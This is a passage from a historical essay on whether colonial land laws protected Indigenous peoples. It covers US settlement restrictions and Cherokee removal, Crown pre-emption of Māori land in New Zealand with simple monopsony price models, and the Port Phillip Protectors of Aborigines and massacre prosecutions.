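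Americans founded their first authorized town north of the Ohio River in 1788, thirteen years after the rush into Kentucky. The law may explain part of that gap, since the 1768 purchase did not include the northern bank. But the Shawnees and their allies also had villages there and fought hard to keep them, destroying much of the United States Army in 1791. Britain's line seems to have delayed people who needed legal title by five to ten years and hardly delayed squatters, except where Indians could enforce it themselves.

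### The Americans bring the rule back

The Declaration of Independence complained that the king had made it harder to acquire new land, yet the new American governments quickly adopted his restrictions. Virginia banned private purchases from Indians in 1776, and in 1779 it declared that squatters north of the Ohio would gain no rights from settling there. Congress issued its own proclamation in September 1783, forbidding settlement on Indian land outside the states and declaring unauthorized purchases void.

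Washington had come to support a boundary that settlers could not cross. In *George Washington to James Duane, September 7, 1783*, written that same month, he warned a New York congressman that letting "Land Jobbers, Speculators, and Monopolisers" overrun the west would cause wars for the benefit of "a few avaricious Men". But he also predicted that gradual settlement would make the Indians retreat as surely as it did the wolves, so he did not expect the boundary to stay where it was.

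Congress put the policy into law with the Trade and Intercourse Act of 1790, the first of a series that it renewed and revised until 1834. The 1790 act made a sale of Indian land invalid unless it took place at a public treaty under federal authority, a rule that tribes would use in lawsuits almost two centuries later. Under an act of 1793, anyone who settled on Indian land, surveyed it or marked trees to claim it could face a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in prison. President Washington signed the 1793 act about 25 years after telling Crawford to mark good land. From 1796 a squatter also forfeited any claim to the land, and the president could use the army to remove him.

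These penalties were much harsher than the king's displeasure, but convictions were rare. The trials took place in frontier towns, where jurors tended to sympathize with defendants or wanted Indian land themselves. Officers who arrested settlers also risked being sued by them.

Evictions were more common. In 1785 soldiers moved along the north bank of the Ohio, driving out squatters and burning cabins. Congress was preparing to sell the land north of the river, so the soldiers were protecting public revenue as much as Indian rights, which fits the legitimation view. In 1809 the army removed about 1,700 people from Cherokee and Chickasaw land in the south. This time the government had no such land to sell. It was removing its own citizens, at public expense, from land that Indians still owned, which supports the restraint view.

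But many of the evicted families came back, and sometimes the government moved the boundary to suit them. When surveyors marked the Cherokee line in Georgia in the late 1790s, they found a settlement under Colonel James Wafford on the Cherokee side. The government left the settlers in place and bought the strip from the Cherokees in 1804.

### Holding settlers back in order to expand

The political scientist Paul Frymer offers one explanation for this mixed record in *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours*. He argues that the early United States was too weak to hold the continent with soldiers, so it used land policy to decide where settlers went and how fast. The government would have to defend settlers who scattered across Indian country, but those who filled one district before moving to the next could secure it themselves and soon outnumber the Indians nearby.

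A government with this plan has good reasons to stop settlers at a boundary temporarily. Frymer's *Building an American Empire* describes policies that restrained settlers to prevent violence, conflict with foreign powers and breakaway states. At other times, the US government hurried settlers into places it wanted to control. In 1842, for example, it offered 160 acres in Florida to settlers who would carry arms and live near the Seminoles.

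Frymer's account explains why officials could evict squatters one year and buy the same land for them a few years later. It also means that an eviction is poor evidence of a lasting commitment to Indian ownership. Whatever the officials' motive, a boundary still gained time for the Indigenous people beyond it. But this protection depended on the government's plans, and once officials wanted a district filled, they had no further reason to keep settlers out.

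### The removal of the Cherokees

The Cherokees had more legal protection than almost any other Indian nation. In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. An American who settled there lost the protection of his own government, and the Cherokees could punish him as they pleased. The Intercourse Acts also applied to their territory.

But in 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that, in return for the state's western land claims, it would buy the Indians' land inside Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The Cherokees gave up large areas over the next two decades, then stopped selling after 1819. Georgia lost patience, and from 1828 it passed laws that placed Cherokee land under its own counties and cancelled the authority of the Cherokee government. Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land soon afterwards.

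Federal soldiers were clearing miners off Cherokee land in 1830 when Georgia's governor asked President Andrew Jackson to withdraw them. Jackson agreed. The Intercourse Act was still in force, but it only allowed a president to use the army against intruders and did not require him to. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act the same year. It gave Jackson money to negotiate land exchanges and stated that it did not authorize violating any existing treaty.

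The Cherokees' best legal chance was the appeal of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among them without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Chief Justice Marshall relied on the treaties and the Intercourse Acts, and he cited the Royal Proclamation of 1763 as evidence that Britain had also recognized Indian nations' right to their land.

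The Supreme Court's ruling was a complete legal victory for the Cherokees, but Georgia kept the missionary Worcester in prison until January 1833 and began distributing Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. The Court had no soldiers, and its ruling concerned Worcester's conviction, so it did not directly order Jackson to protect the Cherokees' land. Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision had been "still born".

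The government still wanted a treaty, and a small Cherokee faction signed one in 1835. John Ross, the Cherokees' principal chief, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, with one vote to spare. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up the Cherokees. Historians commonly estimate that around 4,000 of some 16,000 people died in the camps and on the journey west.

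The Cherokees held out for ten years after Georgia's first law in 1828. At least two of those years came from the treaty of 1835, which gave people until May 1838 to leave. It is hard to judge how much of the rest they owed to law, since Jackson also preferred a signed treaty to a war. They refused to sell for sixteen years, from 1819 to 1835, which shows that an Indian nation could refuse for a time. It does not disprove Rosenthal's claim that the American right to buy always prevailed in the end.

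The treaties may have gained the Cherokees more time than the lawsuits did. The Cherokees kept a homeland for 47 years after the Treaty of Holston, and they built towns and schools, adopted a written constitution and published a newspaper in their own language. But in 1791 the United States was much weaker than in 1830, and settlers had fewer reasons to want the Georgia hills.

About a thousand Cherokees stayed in the mountains of North Carolina. Many of them had separated from the Cherokee Nation after an earlier treaty and argued that the removal treaty did not apply to them. William Holland Thomas, a white merchant whom a local chief had adopted, bought land for them in his own name because the state did not accept them as owners. They kept this land through ordinary private deeds, in steep country that few settlers wanted. Their descendants, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, still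 live there.

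## Did a government monopoly on buying land protect the sellers?

Pre-emption was meant to shield Indigenous owners from dishonest private buyers and to fund colonization from the profit on resale. The best evidence on which purpose mattered more comes from New Zealand.

British officials put both purposes in writing for New Zealand. Te Ara estimates that the Crown bought about two-thirds of the country between 1840 and 1865. Private buyers then competed for much of the rest.

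### Lord Normanby's instructions

English law did not oblige Britain to adopt pre-emption. Daamen (1998), in *The Crown's Right of Pre-emption and FitzRoy's Waiver Purchases*, notes that Britain generally accepted private purchases of native land on the Gold Coast but chose pre-emption for North America, Australia and New Zealand.

In August 1839 Lord Normanby, the minister for the colonies, sent Captain William Hobson to obtain Māori consent to British sovereignty. He also told Hobson to persuade the chiefs to give up land only to the Crown, partly to protect Māori. He worried that speculators had made unfair purchases, and he did not want Māori to sign contracts that would harm them in ways they could not foresee. Hobson was to deal with them by "fair and equal contracts", with an official protector watching, and to leave them any land they needed for their comfort, safety or subsistence.

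In the same instructions, Normanby explained how the colony would pay for itself. Hobson was to buy land for "an exceedingly small proportion" of its resale price, so that after a modest first outlay, sales would fund further purchases. Normanby saw no injustice in this. He thought that much of the land was of no use to Māori and had hardly any market value until British settlers and capital arrived, and he expected Māori to share gradually in the increase. His successor, Lord John Russell, promised Māori 15 to 20% of the profits from resale. *National Overview* (Ward, 1997) finds that this money never materialized in the New Zealand Company's settlements.

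The plan to finance colonization came late. The first draft of the instructions, from January 1839, would have put only a few districts under British rule, mainly to govern the settlers already there and protect Māori. In May the New Zealand Company sent a ship to buy land before the Crown could stop it. The Company followed the theories of Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who wanted colonies to buy land cheaply, sell it at a high price and use the profit to bring more emigrants. Daamen concludes that the Colonial Office in effect adopted those theories when it decided to annex New Zealand.

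The historian Michael Belgrave puts more weight on fear of disorder. According to Daamen, Belgrave's *Pre-emption, the Treaty of Waitangi and the Politics of Crown Purchase* (1997) argues that the Colonial Office had every reason to think the land market was out of control, with dire consequences for Māori, and suggests that it also feared an expensive military intervention. NZHistory's *Land and ideals* supports him, reporting that the House of Lords warned in 1838 that private land deals could lead to serious violence. Belgrave's explanation makes the decision to impose a monopoly look less calculating, but it does not explain why Normanby wanted the purchase price so low.

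### What the Treaty promised

Hobson obtained the concession in the Treaty of Waitangi of February 1840. In the English text of Article 2, which also promised undisturbed possession, the chiefs gave the Queen "the exclusive right of Preemption" over any land its owners wanted to sell, at prices the owners and her agents would agree on. Daamen thinks the monopoly made the condition about price meaningless, because owners who disliked the Crown's offer could not sell to anyone else.

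Most chiefs signed a Māori text, which translated the right of pre-emption as *te hokonga*, a word for buying, selling or barter. The text did not make clear that the Queen would be the only buyer. Chiefs of Ngāti Whatua and Waikato said in 1843 that they had thought she would get the first offer and that they could sell to other Europeans if she declined.

A sole buyer can pay far less than a buyer with only a right of first offer, who has to come close to what others would pay because the owner can otherwise wait and sell to them. Some negotiators also led Māori to expect a good price. Major Thomas Bunbury, who took the Treaty to Coromandel and Thames, told Māori there that the Queen would buy at a "juster valuation" than the speculators.

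### A market with one buyer

A simple example shows how a monopsony affects the price of land and the amount sold. Suppose the owners would sell one block at a price of 1, two blocks at a price of 2 each, and so on, so the price must reach *Q* before they sell the *Q*th block. The price rises because they part first with the land they need least. Suppose also that each block is worth 10 to settlers.

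If many buyers compete, they bid the price up to 10. The owners sell ten blocks and receive 100.

A single buyer that raises its price to get one more block must also pay that higher price for all the others. Its gain is *Q*(10 − *Q*), which is greatest when it buys five blocks at 5 each. The owners receive 25 and keep five blocks they would otherwise have sold, so the monopoly does slow the taking. But it leaves them worse off. At the lowest prices the owners would have accepted, the five blocks they keep are worth 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40, so they have 65 in land and money, compared with 100 under competition.

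If debts or threats make the owners willing to sell the *Q*th block for *Q* − 6, the single buyer's gain becomes *Q*(16 − *Q*), which is largest when it buys eight blocks at 2 each.

| | Blocks sold | Price per block | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing buyers | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Single buyer | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Single buyer, owners under pressure | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The pressure removes more than half of the restraint, and the owners receive less money for more land. If the pressure lowered their asking price by 10 instead of 6, the single buyer would take all ten blocks for nothing. Private buyers can exploit debts too, and if they applied the same pressure, they would buy even more land than the government. A monopoly therefore slows the taking only if the government cannot press owners much harder than private buyers could.

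The single buyer in this example also pays the same price for every block. A government that bargained over each block separately could pay 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on, buying all ten for 55. The Crown bought land in New Zealand through many separate deeds, so its monopoly may have held prices down without greatly reducing the amount of land sold.

The legal scholar Eric Kades made a related argument about the United States in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). He thinks the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* helped the government acquire Indian land at the lowest cost to white Americans, because it stopped them from bidding against each other. By "efficiency" he means this low cost to the colonizers. In his account, the government seldom needed to fight. Settlers near the frontier cleared forests, thinned out the game and spread disease, which made the land less useful to its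 owners and lowered the price they would accept. This works the same way as the pressure in the example, even if no official threatens anyone.

### Sorting out the speculators' claims

The case for protection is strongest for the period just before and after the Treaty. In 1839 an agent of the New Zealand Company claimed to have bought about 20 million acres for goods worth about £45,000, roughly a halfpenny an acre. The Company was soon selling land to settlers at £1 an acre, about 480 times as much. Two Sydney speculators claimed the entire South Island. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner 2000) reports that the private claims are often said to have added up to more than the area of New Zealand.

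The new government set up a commission to examine these purchases. It could reject a claim if the sellers had no authority over the land, the purchase was fraudulent, or the price was below a fixed scale. Claimants sought 9.3 million acres, and the commission found that they had validly bought only 468,000. The Crown capped the size of each purchase, so it kept 142,000 of those acres as surplus. The 8.8 million acres that had not been validly bought went back to Māori.

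This did legally restrain private buyers, though some of the land it "returned" had left Māori hands only on paper. It also weakens the usual defence of the monopoly. If officials could examine a private purchase for fraud and set a minimum price, they could have allowed competition and policed it. Banner thinks the government rejected this option to keep the revenue from resale.

### Kemp's purchase and the price of land

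By 1844 the government had spent slightly more than £4,000 on land and received over £40,000 from selling it. Some of the difference paid for surveys and roads, which made the land worth more. But settlers ran the government mainly for settlers, and Banner argues that the monopoly transferred wealth from Māori to the English population as a whole.

The largest purchases came after 1846, once the government had enough money. In the next seven years it bought 32.6 million acres, just under half of New Zealand, for an average of less than a halfpenny an acre. The biggest was Kemp's purchase of June 1848, in which Henry Tacy Kemp, a government agent, paid Ngāi Tahu £2,000 for a large part of the South Island. The area is usually put at 13.5 million acres or more, which works out to at least 28 acres for a penny.

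Ngāi Tahu could not simply refuse to sell to Kemp. The year before, the government had paid Ngāti Toa, a rival tribe, for land that Ngāi Tahu also claimed. A Ngāi Tahu witness later told an inquiry that Kemp had threatened to give the money to Ngāti Toa and send soldiers if the chiefs did not sign. The deed promised Ngāi Tahu their homes and food-gathering places, with further reserves to follow. Walter Mantell, the official who marked out the reserves, set aside 6,359 acres, about ten acres a person. The sale left Ngāi Tahu without enough land to live on, which Normanby had told Hobson to avoid.

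Mantell later calculated that he had acquired land worth more than £2 million for £5,000 and promises of schools and hospitals. Banner blames most of the difference on the government's monopoly on buying land. He argues persuasively that sellers do not need to know what their land is worth if several buyers do, because those buyers will bid the price up. A single buyer can take advantage of whatever the seller does not know. On this view, Māori inexperience was a reason to allow competing buyers, although officials used it to justify the monopoly.

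The very low price of the South Island is weaker evidence that the monopoly hurt sellers than it looks, because speculators had paid about as little before 1840, when no monopoly existed. Fewer than 3,000 people lived on its 30 million acres, and much of the value in Mantell's estimate depended on settlers who had not yet arrived. Competition in 1848 would probably have raised the price, but nobody knows by how much.

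Banner also collects prices from the North Island. In the currency of the time, 12 pence made a shilling and 20 shillings made a pound.

| Area and years | Buyer | Acres | Average price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wairarapa, 1853–54 | Crown | 2,056,699 | Under 3 pence |
| Hawke's Bay, 1851–62 | Crown | About 1.5 million | Just over 6 pence |
| Auckland area, before 1865 | Crown | 1,643,234 | Just over 1 shilling |
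| Hawke's Bay, 1865–73 | Private buyers | 145,233 | Over 13 shillings 6 pence |

In Hawke's Bay, private buyers paid about 27 times as much as the Crown had. Banner calls the comparison suggestive but warns that land varied in quality and that prices changed for many reasons. Private buyers came later, when there were more settlers, and they bought less than a tenth as much land, quite possibly the best of it. A court had also confirmed the titles they bought.

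A better comparison comes from 1871 to 1884, when the government and private buyers were both active. The government could bar its rivals from any block by announcing that it was negotiating to buy the land. It paid just over 3 shillings an acre, or 53% of the private price. The two may still have bought different kinds of land, but the comparison suggests that the monopoly roughly halved the price. That is a large loss to the sellers, but far smaller than the Hawke's Bay figures imply. Banner adds that private prices were already low in those years, because the government was also selling cheap land it had bought before 1865.

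### FitzRoy's waivers

In the early 1840s the monopoly held back the taking of land, mostly because the government could not afford to buy much. Many Māori who wanted to sell were angry. The colony's Chief Protector of Aborigines reported their complaint that the government would neither buy their land nor let anyone else buy it. Settlers wanted the rule lifted too, and some were buying land illegally.

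Robert FitzRoy, who became governor in December 1843, gave in the following March and allowed private purchases if the buyer paid the government a fee of 10 shillings an acre. The fee was half the £1 an acre he had earlier suggested as a minimum price, but few people could afford to buy on those terms. In October he cut it to a penny an acre, and many purchases followed.

The first fee, of 10 shillings, suggests that London valued pre-emption as a source of income. A government interested only in preventing fraud could have inspected each sale for a small charge. But Lord Stanley, the minister for the colonies, had told FitzRoy that private buyers must not get land more cheaply from Māori than from the government, and that they must contribute to the emigration fund. The fee protected the colony's income from land sales at the expense of the Māori owners, since a settler who had to pay it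 could offer them that much less.

FitzRoy's waivers included some protection, requiring a tenth of each purchase to go to public purposes, "especially the future benefit of the aborigines". But Daamen argues that in practice the Crown neglected its duty to protect the sellers. Lifting the monopoly did not by itself produce the well-policed market that Banner has in mind.

The British government recalled FitzRoy, and his successor, George Grey, restored pre-emption in 1846. A new law made private purchases, previously void, a crime. The following year the colony's Supreme Court ruled in *R v Symonds* that FitzRoy had lacked the power to waive the Crown's right.

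Many Māori preferred competing buyers. As late as 1855 a member of the colony's parliament reported that they were keen to sell to settlers but reluctant to sell to the government. But the people who complained were those who wanted to sell, so their complaints don't prove that the ban on private purchases protected no one. A tribe's land had many owners, and a rule that frustrated a chief who wanted to sell could help relatives who wanted to stay on it.

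### When the sellers combined

A single buyer has less power when the sellers act together. In the mid-1850s tribes across much of the North Island agreed to stop selling land to the government. This became the King movement, in which tribes placed their land under the authority of a Māori king who could forbid its sale. By 1860 sales had almost stopped.

Agreements not to sell land usually collapse, because each member can make a large profit by selling while the price is high. Banner argues that pre-emption helped the King movement avoid this problem. The government would not raise its offer, and nobody else could lawfully make one, so a chief who broke the agreement would get only the usual low price. The old way of selling land also helped, because a sale needed rough agreement within the tribe and a determined minority could block it.

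This is the best evidence in New Zealand that the monopoly slowed the taking of land, though no official intended that effect. The rule protected land in the North Island because tribes there were numerous and organized enough to refuse to sell. Ngāi Tahu, in the South Island, lived under the same rule but lost nearly all their land. That difference fits the view that law followed the balance of power.

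The government did not accept the result. In 1861 Governor Thomas Gore Browne told a Māori assembly that combining to prevent other people from selling was against the law. War over land had already begun in Taranaki. In 1865 the government ended its general monopoly on buying Māori land and let private buyers purchase land that had passed through the Native Land Court. Individuals could sell under the court's titles, so, Banner writes, a minority that had once been able to block a sale could now force one.

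### Did the loss speed up after 1865?

If pre-emption had slowed the taking of land, Māori should have lost land faster once private buyers could compete. The following totals for North Island land still in Māori hands are sums of Ward's district figures.

| Year | Māori land in the North Island (acres) | Share of the island | Main rules on buying since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 23.2 million | 80% | Crown only, except under the 1844 waivers |
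| 1890 | 11.6 million | 40% | Crown only until 1865, then mostly private and Crown buyers |
| 1910 | 7.7 million | 27% | Both until 1894, then Crown only until 1909 |
| 1939 | 2.8 million | 10% | Private and Crown buyers, with some local Crown monopolies |

The share of land in Māori hands halved between 1860 and 1890. This is weak evidence that pre-emption had protected Māori land, because the figures include several million acres that the government confiscated after the wars of the 1860s, some of which it later gave back. The rate of purchase changed little. Māori lost about 5.9 million acres of the North Island through purchases in the twenty years before 1860, or roughly 300,000 a year. Banner estimates that they sold about 11 million acres through the Native Land Court between 1865 and 1899, slightly more than 300,000 a year.

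Land sold much faster after 1865 than in 1860, when the King movement had almost stopped sales, but competition among buyers was only one of the causes. The end of the monopoly coincided with the court's new titles and followed a war that had weakened the tribes most opposed to selling. The government also soon took back much of its power to exclude other buyers, so the post-1865 figures do not reflect a free market. From 1871 it could exclude them from individual blocks for certain purposes, and from 1877 for any purpose. It banned private purchases from 1886 to 1888 and again from 1894 to 1909. During the 1890s it bought 2.3 million acres at an average of 4 shillings an acre, in some cases a fifth of what settlers were offering.

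The record for New Zealand as a whole is even weaker evidence that pre-emption protected sellers. The Crown bought 32.6 million acres between 1846 and 1853, a rate of more than 4 million a year, far higher than in any later period. A monopoly could slow the taking when the government was poor or the sellers were united, but once the government had money and faced a small or divided population, it could buy half the country in seven years.

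Being paid for their land could make little difference to the sellers, as in Wairarapa, in the south-east of the North Island. The government confiscated no large area there, and buyers paid in some form for all the land they acquired, mostly in Crown purchases of the 1850s. Yet a report for the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found that by 1900 landlessness there was as bad as in some districts with confiscation, or worse. Ward's figures make this plausible. In 1890 Māori held 26% of the combined Hawke's Bay and Wairarapa district, compared with 28% of Taranaki and 17% of Waikato, two districts where the government had confiscated large areas.

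### Debt and the single buyer

In the 1870s the government used debt along with its monopoly to acquire Māori land. Under what Māori called the *raihana*, or ration, system, local merchants supplied goods to Māori landowners on credit and billed the government's Native Department. When owners could not repay the department, it used the Native Land Court to take land instead.

Private buyers also lent money to landowners in the hope of getting their land. But a man who owed money to a private creditor could sell to someone else at the market price and pay off the debt. If he owed the government, and it had already announced its interest in his block, he could not legally sell to anyone else and had to accept more or less the government's price. Merchants sometimes overcharged, so an owner might not know how much he owed until the department demanded the land.

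Pressure and monopoly each made the other worse here, though the worked example treats them separately. An owner in debt could not put off selling, and the monopoly left the government as the only buyer. In 1872 the land agent James Mackay expected to get much of the Coromandel Peninsula for no more than 2 shillings an acre, having already paid or guaranteed £1,367 for goods and stores.

The government could also get around owners' collective refusal to sell. In 1921 an official told the Native Minister that Māori were "keenly averse to selling" and that meetings of owners had failed to produce sales. The government had therefore been buying from them one at a time.

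### What ten competing sellers lost

In *Competitive Implications of Land Ownership Institutions*, the economist Richard Meade (2018) estimates how much Māori lost when individual owners of tribal land competed to sell it. His case is Te Aitanga-a-Māhaki, a tribe in Poverty Bay on the North Island's east coast. He tests the "ten-owner rule" in the Native Lands Act of 1865, not pre-emption. Under this rule, the Native Land Court usually named no more than ten people as the owners of a block, although hundreds might have had rights in it. Each of the ten could then sell without asking the rest of the tribe.

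Meade compares ten owners selling land separately with a tribe that sells as a single body. When one owner puts more land on the market, the price falls for all ten, but that owner bears only part of the loss. A tribe would take the whole loss into account, so it would sell less and charge more.

The size of the effect depends on the number of sellers, *n*, and on *ε*, the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount buyers want when the price rises by 1%. If *c* is the cost to an owner of giving up an acre, Meade's model gives a price of:

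*p* = *nεc* / (*nε* + 1)

With an elasticity of −1.2, ten separate sellers charge about 1.09*c*, while a united tribe charges 6*c*, or 5.5 times as much. The tribe would sell 87% less land than the separate sellers but make 7.1 times the profit. With an elasticity of −1.9, the united tribe charges twice as much as the separate sellers, sells 73% less land and makes 5.4 times the profit.

These numbers could easily be wrong. Meade estimated both elasticities from a single set of sales in 1891, which the tribe made in financial distress, and he got the second by leaving out four blocks that did not fit the pattern. A slightly different elasticity, −1.1, would make the united tribe's price ten times higher instead of 5.5. The model also assumes that the tribe could act as a monopolist, but settlers who found its price too high could have looked for land in other districts. The tribe paid for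 the work as part of a claim before the Waitangi Tribunal, but Meade discloses this and explains his method clearly enough for others to check it.

His basic point is sound even if the true losses were much smaller. It is not a defence of pre-emption, although a single buyer and a single seller both reduce the amount of land sold. A single buyer does this by offering a low price, so the owners keep more land but have less money. A single seller holds out for a high price, so the owners can keep more land and still earn more from what they sell.

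## Did the Protectors of Aborigines protect anyone?

Lord Normanby wanted an official protector to watch over the Crown's purchases of Māori land. Britain had already appointed protectors for part of Australia. The idea came from a House of Commons committee, which Thomas Fowell Buxton chaired from 1835 to 1837, soon after Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire.

In its 1837 report, the committee harshly criticized British colonization. It wrote that native peoples had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil" and that Europeans had treated them as thieves for living on it. It also argued that justice would save money. Britain had just spent £241,884 on a frontier war in southern Africa, far more than the committee thought the conquered land was worth.

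The committee advised against treaties because the two sides were so unequal. It distrusted settlers, so it wanted the executive government to take charge of protection. Furphy (2020), in *Philanthropy or Patronage?*, describes this as philanthropic supervision of the colonies from London. The plan depended on a few sympathetic men in office, above all Lord Glenelg, the minister for the colonies, who resigned in February 1839 just as the protectors were starting work.

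Buxton's supporters seldom wanted colonization to stop. In August 1838 the Quaker James Backhouse posted copies of the 1837 Select Committee report to at least 26 influential people in Australia. Edmonds and Laidlaw (2019), in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines*, found that many of the recipients, including Quakers and clergymen, later took up a great deal of Aboriginal land.

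### Five men for Port Phillip

The largest experiment was in the Port Phillip District of New South Wales, which later became Victoria. George Augustus Robinson was Chief Protector on £500 a year, with four assistants on £250 each. Three of the assistants, James Dredge, Edward Stone Parker and William Thomas, were Methodist schoolteachers. The fourth, Charles Sievwright, was a former army officer with gambling debts. Between them they had to cover an area slightly larger than Great Britain.

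Public Record Office Victoria's *Chief Protector of Aborigines* lists the duties Governor George Gipps gave the Protectors. Each assistant protector was to travel with the Aboriginal people of his district, learn their language, count them, teach their children and encourage them to farm. He was also to prevent "encroachment upon their property", although the government was licensing squatters to graze sheep on the same land.

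The protectors were also magistrates, so they could take statements and arrest suspects. The committee had wanted them to investigate every killing of an Aboriginal person and organize the defence of any Aboriginal person accused of a crime. But they had no power to keep a squatter off a run. Most of them had expected to be missionaries, and one of them, Dredge, resigned in 1840, complaining that he had never wanted to be a magistrate.

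Settlers hated the scheme, partly because the colony's income from land sales paid for it. According to eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate*, the government spent £24,000 on it in 1839–43 and £17,000 in 1843–50, so average yearly spending fell by more than half. The cuts began in 1842, after Charles La Trobe, who ran the district for Gipps, reported that the system was bound to fail. The government abolished the scheme in 1849 on the advice of a committee of the colony's legislature.

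Gipps had little faith in the protectors but was wary of them. In 1840 he warned La Trobe that "persons perhaps more powerful than the Government" would believe their reports and act on them. Thompson's argument depends on an audience of this kind, and for a short time the protectors informed those people from within the colony.

### Killings that reached a court

La Trobe ordered the protectors to investigate violence between settlers and Aboriginal people, and their first attempts went badly. Parker concluded that mounted police had shot as many as 40 people on the Campaspe River, nearly a whole clan. *Superintendent La Trobe and the amenability of Aboriginal people to British law* (Thiele 2009) describes how the case failed when the attorney-general asked for Parker's source. Parker had heard the story second-hand, and it came originally from a man whose word nobody trusted.

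Sievwright made a different mistake when two brothers confessed to him that they had killed several Aboriginal people. He took their confessions under oath, which English law did not allow because a suspect who feared a perjury charge might not be speaking freely. The prosecutor therefore could not use the statements.

Patton (2006), in *Unequal Justice*, traces the prosecutions of Europeans in the district. These are the main cases, including one from before the protectors arrived:

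| Year | Accused | Alleged crime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | A convict shepherd | Shooting a man tied to a tree | The trial collapsed because the witnesses had fled |
| 1839 | Two shepherds | Shooting two men | The Crown dropped the murder charges and prosecuted them for burning the bodies |
| 1841 | George Bolden, a squatter | Shooting a man on his run | The Crown dropped the murder charge, and the jury acquitted him of a lesser one |
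| 1843 | Three settlers | Shooting three women and a child at Muston's Creek | Acquitted of murder |
| 1845 | Three policemen | Shooting a man known as Jim Crow | Acquitted of murder |
| 1847 | A settler | Shooting an Aboriginal person | Two months in jail |

By Robinson's account, the settler sentenced to two months in 1847 was the first in the district to be convicted of violence against an Aboriginal person. No court there convicted a European of murdering an Aboriginal person. In the same period the authorities hanged five Aboriginal men and transported four for attacks on Europeans.

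An overseer swore that Jim Crow had threatened his life. A magistrate who was also a squatter issued a warrant for using threatening language, and the police shot Jim Crow when he refused to put down his spears. The main witness at the policemen's trial was another overseer, who had pressed for the arrest and ridden with the police. He said an Aboriginal man called Jacky Jacky had also been there, but the court could not hear Jacky Jacky's evidence. The jury acquitted the policemen without leaving the room.

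Better protectors might have won a case or two. Judge Willis attacked Sievwright's methods at Bolden's trial, and *This Week in Port Phillip 1841* (2016) agrees that Willis had cause, since Sievwright had falsely told Bolden that searchers had found the dead man's body. But the original murder charge had rested on an Aboriginal witness's account, which even a skilled protector could not have brought into court.

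### The rule against unsworn testimony

A witness in an English court had to swear an oath, and judges accepted an oath only from someone who believed in a God and an afterlife. They assumed Aboriginal people generally did not. Without an oath, an Aboriginal person could not testify or swear the complaint needed for an arrest warrant. Robinson estimated that in nine out of ten attacks on Aboriginal people, the only witnesses were Aboriginal. Any Europeans present had usually taken part or worked with those who had.

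In 1839 the New South Wales legislature passed a bill, subject to London's approval, to let courts admit Aboriginal testimony if other evidence supported it. The British government disallowed it in 1840 because its lawyers thought hearing a witness who did not know of God went against the principles of English law. A new minister then allowed similar laws in Western Australia and South Australia, and in 1843 Parliament gave colonial legislatures the power to pass such laws themselves.

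By then New South Wales had a partly elected legislature in which squatters were powerful, and it rejected the bill in 1844 and again in 1849. William Wentworth, one of its leading members, compared Aboriginal testimony to "the chatterings of the ourang-outang". A squatter told Robinson more frankly that settlers opposed the bill "because so many are implicated in killing Natives". New South Wales did not accept such evidence until 1876.

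The lawyers behind the disallowance of 1840 seem to have applied a principle without much thought for the result. After 1843 the rule against Aboriginal testimony survived because men with an interest in it had votes, which fits the view that law followed power. The fight to keep the rule also suggests that settlers expected such testimony to lead to convictions, since few would have fought so hard over evidence they thought juries would ignore.

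### Myall Creek

On 10 June 1838, a party of stockmen, nearly all convicts or former convicts, killed at least 28 Aboriginal people, mostly women, children and old men, at Myall Creek in the north of New South Wales. The station's superintendent reported the killings, a police magistrate spent weeks collecting evidence, and a convict hut-keeper who had seen the victims led away agreed to testify for the prosecution.

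The Crown tried eleven men in November for the murder of one old man. Local landowners paid for the men's lawyers, and the jury quickly acquitted all eleven. Dredge, on his way to Port Phillip, was in the courtroom and wrote in his diary that he had never seen a murder "more clearly proved". The attorney-general, John Plunkett, then charged seven of the eleven with murdering a child. A second jury convicted them, and Gipps let them hang that December despite an uproar among the colonists.

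Colonial law could therefore punish white men for killing Aboriginal people, even over the objections of rich settlers. But the case had advantages that the protectors never had all at once: a European who reported the killings, a European witness, a capable magistrate and a determined prosecutor. The one free man in the party, a landowner's son named John Fleming, escaped and never stood trial. Plunkett held the other four suspects in the hope that an Aboriginal witness called Davey could learn enough Christianity to take the oath. Davey disappeared, and the four men were released.

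Historians often claim that the hangings drove such killings into secrecy rather than stopping them. The best evidence comes from Gippsland, in the east of the Port Phillip District, where no protector had a station. In 1846 a young squatter there, Henry Meyrick, wrote to his family that settlers had murdered at least 450 people and that the killings were "kept very secret as the penalty would certainly be hanging". Robinson also heard that settlers were using poison, though he blamed the testimony rule rather than the hangings.

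The claim is probably half right. Meyrick's letter shows that settlers feared the law eight years after Myall Creek and kept killing anyway. But settlers were already hiding killings before the hangings, since the Myall Creek killers had burned the bodies. Nobody can know how many settlers decided against a raid because of the risk, since massacres that did not happen left no record. Patton thinks fear of more hangings helped defeat the evidence bill in 1844, in which case the Myall Creek prosecution, the most successful of the period, made later ones harder.

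### Prisoners, rations and refuges

The protectors sometimes did more good outside the murder trials. In 1840 Gipps sent Major Lettsom to deal with attacks on livestock and authorized him to take hostages if he could not find those responsible. Lettsom asked Thomas to hand over people from each of the tribes gathered near Melbourne. Thomas refused, saying the request amounted to martial law. In October Lettsom's soldiers seized more than 300 people anyway and drove them to a stockade with bayonets. Parker got most of them released, though the government held 35 for about a month and put ten on trial.

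Furphy adds that Robinson had attended the meeting where the raid was planned and, according to Dredge, did nothing to prevent it. Two assistants had thus done their job, while Robinson, their chief, had gone along with the government.

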